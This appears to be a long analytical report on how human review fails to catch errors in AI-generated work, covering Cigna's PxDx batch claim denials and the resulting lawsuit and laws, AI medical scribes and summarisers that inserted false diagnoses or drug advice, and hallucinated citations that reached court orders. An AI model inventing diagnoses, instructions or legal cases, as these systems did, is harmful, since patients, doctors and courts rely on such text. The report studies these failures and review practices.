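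Drozd was ruling on the pleadings, so he had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, including the 1.2 seconds. He did not find that Cigna had actually worked this way. He considered evidence only on whether PxDx had processed the claims of Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, and two others. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for these three. They offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their claims, including Kisting-Leung's $198 ultrasound bill.

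Randall Rentsch's claims show how little a patient can learn from a disclosure. According to the complaint, he received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he learned what Cigna was doing only seven years later, from ProPublica's article. Judge Drozd held that, because of the letter, two of his claims were filed too late. His claim for breach of fiduciary duty survived because its shorter time limit runs only from "actual knowledge" of the breach. Cigna has since denied sending the letter.

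The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. By August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

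Even if the plaintiffs win, patients might not get their money back. Drozd held that the plaintiffs could still seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, even with the benefits claim gone. They also want Cigna to give up money it gained from the denials, but he did not decide whether that remedy is available.

### Why few patients object

The plaintiffs allege that Cigna counted on patients not appealing, because only about 0.2 percent of policyholders do. That figure comes from an analysis of 2021 data on plans sold through the public insurance marketplaces, not Cigna's employer plans. It is also a share of denials, not of policyholders. Insurers issued more than 49 million denials that year, and customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them, according to PBS News Hour.

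In a company document that ProPublica saw, Cigna gave a higher estimate, predicting appeals against 5 percent of PxDx denials. On 300,000 denials, that would be 15,000 appeals. The other 285,000 would go unchallenged unless the doctor resubmitted the claim.

People appeal more often when more is at stake. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna in 2023 that members of the company's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80 percent of the refusals they appealed were overturned. This suggests that a denial is not necessarily correct just because no one challenged it. The 80 percent figure shouldn't be applied to PxDx, though, because the Medicare patients were still waiting for care and those with strong cases were presumably more likely to appeal.

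A PxDx denial is typically for a few hundred dollars. The patient may think the denial is right, pay because an appeal is too much trouble, or ignore the letter because the doctor has absorbed the cost. Cigna's letters explain how to appeal, but a medical director's signature suggests that a doctor has already considered the case.

This makes it cheap for the insurer to deny claims by default. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, described the economics to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

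### What SB 1120 and similar laws require

ProPublica's article led the congressional committee to request Cigna's records, and two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. California's legislature went further and passed SB 1120 (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, cited the same low appeal rate, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025).

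The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarises the central rules. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may determine medical necessity, and no AI, algorithm or software tool may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The decision must rest on the patient's own medical information, not "solely on a group dataset". Another law firm, Proskauer (2024), notes that the professional must also be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues.

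The first rule was largely in place already. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes existing law as leaving such decisions to licensed professionals, and the plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung* accuse Cigna of breaking that older law. SB 1120 makes it harder to argue over what kind of software PxDx is, because it covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" (quoted in Reed Smith, 2024), and Cigna itself calls PxDx software. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the new law also appears to cover reviews after treatment, so Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx processes only bills.

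An insurer could still argue that a diagnosis code is part of the patient's own medical information, and that a doctor who signs a batch has made the determination. Drozd's reading of the older law suggests that the second argument would fail if the doctor had merely pushed a button. But the central rules set no minimum review time and do not specify which records the doctor must open.

Other states have different rules. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It would therefore apply to denials signed in batches, whatever technology produced them. Texas's Senate Bill 815, passed the same year, instead bars automated systems from making adverse determinations in whole or in part.

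State insurance laws generally do not apply to plans in which employers pay the claims themselves, a common arrangement that the US Department of Labor oversees. Where SB 1120 applies, violations can bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Reed Smith, but a regulator first has to find out what the doctor did, which the signed letter does not show. ProPublica relied on internal spreadsheets, and in *Kisting-Leung* Cigna has had to produce nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

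## AI-written medical notes and messages that pass review with errors in them

A healthy man in his mid-20s in London, who had never had diabetes, opened a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check-up for people with diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked him about the diagnosis, and they went through his notes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that the diagnosis came from a summary marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from Anima Health, processes documents that arrive at a doctor's practice and suggests a summary and codes for a member of staff to check.

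In this case a staff member had opened the summary and seen that it was wrong, whereas Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files.

### How the false summary got into the record

The summary appeared in the patient's record around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, with "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" as the cause. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs and doses. None of this was accurate, according to the patient and other medical records that Nolan saw. The address on the document was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

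That address looks like filler from a sample document, so a checker had a fair chance of noticing it. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a medical summariser at the practice spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". The false diagnoses went into the record and presumably led to the screening invitation.

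Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". He also said that Annie only makes suggestions, and that a human must review every document before the practice acts on it or files it. The two statements are compatible, because a human did review this one. On paper, the practice held every draft by default, but the system evidently let a single save release either the corrected or the uncorrected version, so the summariser's objection had no effect once the wrong one was saved.

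The number of false records a practice files depends on how many false drafts the software produces and what share of them the staff let through, so "human error" fairly describes only the last step. Suppose that staff miss one false draft in 200. If the software produces 20 false drafts a year, the practice will file about one false record a decade. If it produces 1,000, the same staff will file about five a year. Another NHS employee made a similar point to Nolan, calling such mistakes "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

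Annie is registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as a Class I medical device, the category for low-risk items such as bandages and examination lights. Nolan explains that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before it enters the record, whereas Noble's rule requires only "a human". The low-risk label therefore depends on the clinician's review working. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that a tool that summarises text changes it and so acquires a medical purpose. Anima and several other companies are now seeking registration in Class 2a, which has stricter controls.

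The harm to the patient was limited to a worrying evening and some time spent requesting his records, because he was young, he knew his own history, and a nurse happened to ask.

### Errors that patients notice first

Annie works on existing documents, whereas an AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. The use of scribes is spreading quickly in Britain. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, found that 14 percent were using one. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* reports that about 40 percent say they have used one. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that users must check each note or letter before adding it to the record and are responsible for its accuracy.

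Patients have found errors that got past this check. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began researching AI scribes after people told its local branches that scribes were putting errors into their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from patients. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a misdiagnosis in a summary. The clinic eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read the notes on the NHS app and did not recognise the conversation they described.

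The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives further examples from the watchdog's warning:

- A test result of "null demyelination" lost its first word, so the patient heard that they had nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
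- A note had a doctor telling the patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

The Next Web argues that these are slightly garbled sentences and that hallucinations didn't mislead anyone. That fits the first two cases, but the Prozac advice appears to be a hallucination in the ordinary sense, since nobody in the room had said anything like it.

Reports from 44 volunteers cannot show how common such errors are, and people with a complaint are more likely to write in. One volunteer said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch England accepts that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. GPs who use scribes are similarly divided. Of the 141 users in the 2025 survey, 45 reported errors often or always and 20 reported errors with significant or critical implications, but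 78 rated the output better than standard notes. The error counts include only errors that the doctors noticed.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI scribes, reports that 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-drafted notes were hallucinated, and that 44 percent of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. At those rates, a clinic producing 20-sentence notes would get about one such error for every eight notes. Drafts also left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts, with major consequences in about a sixth of cases. The review covers research up to the end of 2025, so newer products may do better. Ontario's auditor general found that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented content, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's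 AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A doctor who has seen six more patients may no longer remember that an earlier one mentioned a migraine prescription. AI scribes make this worse by letting doctors stop taking their own notes. Some products keep the recording and others delete it, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it leaves the doctor with only memory to check the note against.

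The patient was also in the room and has only one consultation to remember, while the clinician might have thirty. Patients are therefore good at checking what was said, though less good at noticing a wrong drug or dose. But they usually see the note only after it has entered the record, if at all. Of the 2,795 people in the Healthwatch England poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but a patient who doesn't know that software wrote the note has less reason to check it.

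### Four faulty drafts and twenty doctors

Anecdotes include only the errors that somebody eventually found. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know. Biro and colleagues (2025) used such drafts in an experiment on replies to patients' online messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it.

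Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and on average a doctor missed about two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors, or seven to nine of them, sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Because at least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine left the draft unedited, at least four must have edited the draft and still sent the error.

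It is surprising that the misspelled drug name passed review, because Beck's crowdworkers caught most errors of roughly that kind. But the crowdworkers were asked to check whether a single figure was right, whereas the doctors were replying to a patient and already had a polite draft.

Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use. This was understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had nothing seriously wrong with them. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the doctors less alert to the bad ones.

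The study had a small sample of 20 doctors from one hospital system, and no one would be harmed if they were careless. Like Beck's experiment, it had no comparison group working without AI help, so some of the doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The task was also easier than handling a real inbox, with only 18 messages and errors in more than a fifth of the drafts.

Later studies suggest that the result was not due to chance. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8 percent of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Ashoo also describes a randomised trial with doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Those who saw recommendations from an error-prone model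 reached 76 percent accuracy, against 90 percent in the control group, even though they could consult standard medical references. The difficulty of the task is less likely to explain this result, because similar doctors in the control group did better without the bad advice.

### Discharge papers for children

All of those experiments used invented cases, but a trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026 followed real patients leaving a children's emergency department. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, the researchers randomly assigned 153 children either to discharge papers that staff assembled from standard templates or to papers drafted by a language model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. A doctor signed off each draft before it became final.

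The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, or 83 percent, but they caught one kind of error much more often than another. The model had added 22 statements that nothing in the child's record supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 medical abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors caught only six, so the other 16 went into the final papers. A manager who saw only the edit rate would probably conclude that the review was working.

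The counts are small, and several errors may have come from the same draft or the same doctor, but a difference between 82 and 27 percent is hard to put down to chance. Yesil's explanation is that a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks plausible. A doctor who has just examined the child may recognize an added symptom or treatment as new. A wrong expansion replaces shorthand that was in the notes with a proper medical term, where the reader expects one. ("MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.) To catch the error, the doctor has to check a phrase that reads normally against the original notes.

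The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, with or without AI. This is evidence in favour of the workflow, since a low catch rate need not mean much harm if the missed errors are minor. But the sample was small. When an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate at about 3/*n*, which is about 5 percent for the 58 AI-drafted records. The trial therefore rules out frequent serious errors but not a rate of one in 100, which a busy emergency department would notice over a year.

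Families understood the AI-drafted papers about as well as the conventional ones. The trial took place in a single department, and the researchers did not track the children's long-term health.

### When human editing removes most of the errors

There is also good evidence that review can work. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American healthcare organisations. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made a careful transcript of every recording and compared it with the note at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including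 indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

| Stage of the note | Errors of any kind | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

In a passage on how clinicians edit and approve drafts, O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came before the doctors saw the notes. Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 clinically significant errors, or 91 percent. The doctors then cut the remaining 41 to 21, a reduction of about half, which is still better than the doctors did in Biro's experiment.

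Dictated notes were easier to check than an AI scribe's notes. The transcriptionists had the recording, and correcting text was their whole job. The doctors had composed every sentence themselves. Speech recognition in 2016 also often made obvious errors, such as turning "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", which language models seldom do.

Errors in this study also passed review when the resulting text made sense. One doctor prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software left out the "PRN", which turned an optional dose into a regular one. Neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

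More recent trials have had doctors edit drafts written by language models. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital write discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Assessors who did not know how each document was produced rated the edited documents above the unaided ones in most respects, and the unedited drafts lowest. The hospital's eye department co-developed the software, and the sample was small, but the result fits the idea that a doctor and a model can correct each other.

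But editing did not clearly save time. Takayama and colleagues estimate that a discharge summary took about seven and a half minutes to write from scratch and about a minute less to edit from a draft, while referrals took almost a minute longer with a draft. Neither difference was statistically significant. If careful checking takes nearly as long as writing, much of the time a hospital hopes to save has to come from spending less time on checking.

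Editing can also remove correct material. In a South Korean study, six emergency doctors each wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 cases and later edited AI drafts for the same patients. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on completeness, correctness, conciseness and clinical usefulness. But they scored slightly lower on completeness than the raw AI drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5), evidently because the doctors had cut some material that the assessors thought belonged there.

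### Drafts that go nowhere unless someone uses them

The doctors in Biro's study had a draft for every reply and were asked to review it. In a working clinic, staff can usually ignore the draft and write their own answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) shows how 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system made that choice between October 2023 and August 2024. The researchers used audit logs, which automatically record what each user does in the medical records system, so they did not have to rely on what staff remembered.

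The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that never received one. Overall, staff used 19.4 percent of the drafts, presumably counting only messages that somebody answered, since otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. Drafts were held by default, so no patient received one that staff had ignored. A draft consultation note, by contrast, is already on its way into the record, and the doctor has to intervene to change it.

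The difference affects how many faulty drafts reach patients. Suppose staff use 19.4 percent of faulty drafts and, as in Biro's experiment, miss the error in two-thirds of those they use. About 13 percent of the faulty drafts would go out with the error intact. If staff had to start every reply from the draft, the figure would be about 67 percent, and if the system sent drafts automatically, it would be 100 percent. The two rates behind the 13 percent come from different settings, and staff probably skip bad drafts more often than good ones, which would lower the figure. Patients are protected here largely because staff do not like the drafts very much, and that could change. In New York, better instructions to the model raised use from 12 to 20 percent.

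Other health systems found similar reluctance. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live trials in which staff used 12, 17.5 and 20 percent of drafts. In the second trial, they used only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. So the doctors in Biro's experiment, who sent many drafts untouched, may have been less selective than doctors are at work. People may also be less careful with the drafts they do use when they are working on real patients and no researcher is watching. Audit logs cannot settle this, because they record what staff did with a draft and not whether it was correct.

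Reading unused drafts also takes time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving in the New York study at about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing drafts might cancel out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. A doctor who ignores a draft for that reason has made a sensible decision, but the log will look the same as if the doctor had never seen the draft.

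### What a signature or an edit proves

A signature on a medical note identifies who took responsibility for it, which matters if someone has to answer for a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that the text is correct. Doctors had signed all 217 notes in Zhou's study, including the 17 that still contained a clinically significant error. The time between a note's return to the doctor and the signature ranged from zero minutes to 146 days, with a median of almost a day, but a long wait doesn't show how much time the doctor spent reading the note.

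An edit is better evidence of attention, because the doctor must have opened the draft to make it. The 48 edited discharge drafts show that the department was not releasing drafts automatically or signing them in batches. But an edit shows attention only to the words that changed. The same doctors left 16 wrong expansions in place, and several of Biro's doctors improved a reply without correcting the wrong information it gave the patient. The summariser who checked Annie's work did make corrections, but nobody saved the corrected version.

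To find out what reviewers miss, a hospital has to look at the errors that remain in finished documents. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records, which a computer can do easily. That comparison shows which sentences survived, but somebody still has to check them against the recording, the original letter or the patient's chart to find out which are false. This is slow work, and Zhou's team played each recording repeatedly at different speeds. In a subset of 33 notes, each of the two people marking errors still missed about 22 percent of the errors the other found, although most of the disagreements concerned minor wording.

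A hospital can check a sample of its notes for errors that passed review, or it can plant known errors and count how many reviewers correct. For AI scribes, checking a sample requires keeping at least some recordings until someone has compared the notes with them, which means asking patients to accept that recordings of their consultations will be kept longer.

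## Court filings and orders that nobody checked

Invented court cases ought to be among the easiest AI errors to stop, because a lawyer with a legal database can check whether a case exists in a minute or two. Checking an AI-drafted medical note is harder, since the doctor needs a recording or a good memory. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who has taught legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which courts have dealt with these errors. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

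Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, usually fake citations. It includes some cases where someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and it leaves out fake cases that no judge noticed. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

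An invented case in a lawyer's brief does limited damage if the opposing lawyer or the judge catches it. Sometimes neither does, and the case ends up in the court's order. Judges' staff have also put false material into orders.

### Drafts that reached the docket unreviewed

In July 2025 lawyers in two unrelated federal cases told the judges that their rulings contained false statements. On 20 July Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, his order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law and mentioned four people who had nothing to do with the case. On 30 June Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a securities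 suit involving the company CorMedix. His opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and to earlier courts, and gave the opposite of the actual outcome for some of the cases it cited.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges what had happened. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draw together public information from the case file. Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. In almost the same words, each judge wrote that drafts normally go through several levels of review, but that an early draft had reached the docket, the court's official record, without that review.

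Both chambers were therefore supposed to hold a draft until it had been reviewed. But reviewing and docketing were separate steps, and evidently nothing prevented someone from docketing an unreviewed draft. A similar gap let the staff member at the London medical practice save the wrong version of a summary. Neither judge said who had docketed the draft or whether he had read it himself.

In each case, the losing side found the errors. Wingate's draft stayed up for three days and Neals's for more than three weeks. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advises litigants to check every adverse decision for hallucinations, since checking is cheaper than an appeal. The advice is sensible, but it gives the winning side little reason to check and makes the losing side pay to proofread the court's work.

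The judges also had to decide what to do with the false text. Wingate took his order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected one, which the Senate committee described as backdated. He first called the errors "clerical", and later said he meant a failure to confirm facts, not a mistake in the legal reasoning. Neals withdrew his opinion and acknowledged in a footnote to the final one that a preliminary draft had gone out by accident. Both judges said they did not want anyone to cite the faulty versions. Grassley wanted them to put the originals back so the public could see what the courts had done. Both concerns are reasonable, and a court could meet them by leaving the original on the docket with a prominent notice that it was withdrawn.

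### What the two judges changed

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff also print each cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting with a written one. He also wrote that he had strengthened his multi-level review, but gave no details.

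The printouts should stop invented cases, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. They would have helped less with Wingate's own order, where most of the errors the Senate committee listed concerned the parties and the facts. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* adds that the order referred to declarations that did not exist. To catch those errors, someone has to check the draft against the case file, and the second clerk might do that. The printouts also help because a draft without them is visibly unfinished.

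Neals's written policy makes it harder for an intern to plead ignorance, but this intern had already broken two bans. A ban also doesn't help the reviewer spot a violation. And it can't keep AI out of chambers entirely because, as Neals acknowledged, ordinary research tools now have AI features that users can't avoid.

Neither judge described a measure that would stop someone from docketing the wrong file again. Version-bound approval addresses that problem directly by tying a sign-off to one exact version of a document, so that any later change cancels it. It is unclear how often the problem occurs in the federal courts. Their administrative office has set up an AI task force and issued interim guidance, but it told Grassley that it does not systematically track AI incidents nationally.

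### A lawyer who filed the wrong draft

Barry Leff, a Florida lawyer, offered much the same explanation as the judges, but with less success. Representing JMOR Properties, he had asked an appeal court to review an order that cancelled a default, which is a formal record that a defendant failed to respond. He wrote that the court had "repeatedly entertained, and granted" such requests, and cited as an example a decision by that court that did not exist. The court had no jurisdiction over such requests and dismissed this one on 30 June 2026.

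Leff told the judges that he normally has AI software research and draft a document, then checks every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time and had taken out all the false citations, but had opened the wrong version while making his last edits and filed the AI's first draft. He sent the court the version he had meant to file and promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the right one.

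In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal did not decide whether Leff's explanation was true, because checking a different document would not have fulfilled his duty to verify the citations in the one he filed. The court referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline, relying on a sanctions provision that the Florida Supreme Court (2026) had brought into force in June.

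The Australian tax office escaped the consequences of a letter it sent to Pintarich by showing that no official had meant what it said. A lawyer cannot disown a court filing that way. The Florida approach is easier to apply because the court only has to read what it received, not work out what the lawyer was thinking.

Leff's corrected version was not much better. Florida courts had settled the point against his client by 1979, and many later decisions agreed, but he cited none of the controlling cases. He had apparently checked the citations the software gave him but not looked for cases it had left out. Doctors who edit AI-drafted notes also have trouble catching omissions, but the judges pointed out that Leff could have found the missing cases with an ordinary search.

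Nobody appeared for the other side, so it was left to the judges to catch the invented case. They were unusually well placed to do so because the petition attributed it to their own court.

### Proposed orders

A proposed order is a court order that one party's lawyer drafts for the judge to sign. Often the judge has already announced a decision at a hearing and asks a lawyer to write it up. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes this as "pretty common" in some trial courts. The practice saves judges time, and the signed order is supposed to be as much the judge's own as one written in chambers.

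The order has no effect until the judge signs it, so this is a hold default with a highly qualified reviewer. But a judge who has already decided the case will naturally check whether the draft gives the right result, and may pay less attention to the authorities it cites. The drafter is an advocate and is likely to reuse passages from a brief. If the brief cites an invented case, that case can become part of the court's reasoning when the judge signs the order.

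Georgia's appeal courts dealt with three such orders in less than a year. The Court of Appeals of Georgia addressed one in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), and the Georgia Supreme Court addressed another in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026). The other case is *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman quotes the key passage of that opinion in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*.

| Case | Who drafted the order | What was false in it | What the appeal court did | Consequence for the lawyer |
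|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* (June 2025) | Apparently the husband's lawyer | Both cases it cited were fictitious | Vacated it and ordered a new hearing | $2,500 penalty, payable to the wife |
| *Payne* (May 2026) | A prosecutor | At least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point | Vacated it and told the trial court to write a new one | Six-month suspension from practice before the Georgia Supreme Court, and 12 extra hours of training |
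| *Henry County Schools* (June 2026) | The plaintiffs' lawyer | At least one fictitious case, plus misquotations | Overturned it | A rebuke, in the passage Berman quotes |

### Three orders in Georgia

Nimat Shahid's husband divorced her in 2022 after serving the papers by publication, which means giving public notice to someone whose address is unknown. She had moved to Texas and argued that he had not made a proper effort to find her. The trial court refused to reopen the case, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited.

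Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch did not address the point, and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were to fictitious or irrelevant cases. Lynch cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The Georgia judges held that the fake cases rebutted this presumption, and that they could not meaningfully review the order because of its defect. They made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order. They imposed the penalty, the largest the law allows, for Lynch's conduct on appeal.

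In *Payne*, Hannah Payne asked for a new trial after being sentenced to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney on the case, used AI software to draft the State's briefs opposing the request and the proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the trial judge signed the order as Leslie had drafted it.

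When the case reached the Georgia Supreme Court, Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked Leslie whether her draft order had contained the nonexistent cases. She said she did not believe so, and that the order had later been revised. The justices noted that the same cases appeared in her briefs and demanded a written explanation. A week later, she admitted using AI. She also listed 12 more unsupported citations from her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her Supreme Court brief.

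Andrew Fleischman, the opposing lawyer, told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations either. So the prosecutor, the defence and the trial judge had all missed them. The justices did not hold Fleischman's silence against his client. They sent the case back for a new order and barred the lawyers on both sides from drafting it. They also urged trial judges to assume, when reading proposed orders, that AI may have written them.

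The justices disagreed only about whether to admonish the Clayton County District Attorney's office as well as Leslie. The majority did so because she had filed the documents on the office's behalf. Two justices dissented. They thought a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff, and that this one had done enough by apologising, disciplining Leslie and promising new policies. Nobody had yet decided whether Payne deserved a new trial, and the majority acknowledged that the affair had sidetracked them from her appeal.

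*Henry County Schools* arose from three race discrimination suits by Black former principals. Elletson (2026) reports in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* that the appeals court held the school district immune from some of the claims. The order the trial court signed cited an invented case, but that was probably not its worst error. It also relied on federal law about motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, and ignored binding Georgia precedent. The appeals judges called it "troubling" that the plaintiffs' lawyer had submitted such an order and "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors. A judge who checked only that each cited case existed would still have missed the other errors.

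### A dog, a blogger and an order that the losing side wrote

California's leading case on the subject concerns visiting rights to a dog called Kyra. Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership in 2022, and two years later Torres asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of the dog. *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of training materials from the State Bar of California, reprints the appeal court's full opinion.

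Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that she would rely on two precedents, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*. The citation she gave for *Twigg* leads to an unrelated criminal case. *Teegarden* is a real case with a different citation, but it concerns financial support for a disabled husband. Munoz repeated the *Twigg* citation in a declaration to the court, and Torres did not question it in reply.

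The court commissioner refused visits and told Torres's lawyer to write the order, although Torres had lost. The lawyer's draft cited both fictional cases as reasons for the ruling. The commissioner approved it as matching her decision at the hearing.

*Twigg* had come from a Reddit article by a blogger who called herself Sassafras Patterdale. A paralegal friend had sent the article to Munoz, who shared it with Bonar over a family dinner. Bonar cited both cases again on appeal. When Torres's side finally pointed out that the cases did not exist, she accused them of incompetence and supplied a decision date and two more references for *Twigg*, all fictitious. She later conceded that these might have come from AI tools.

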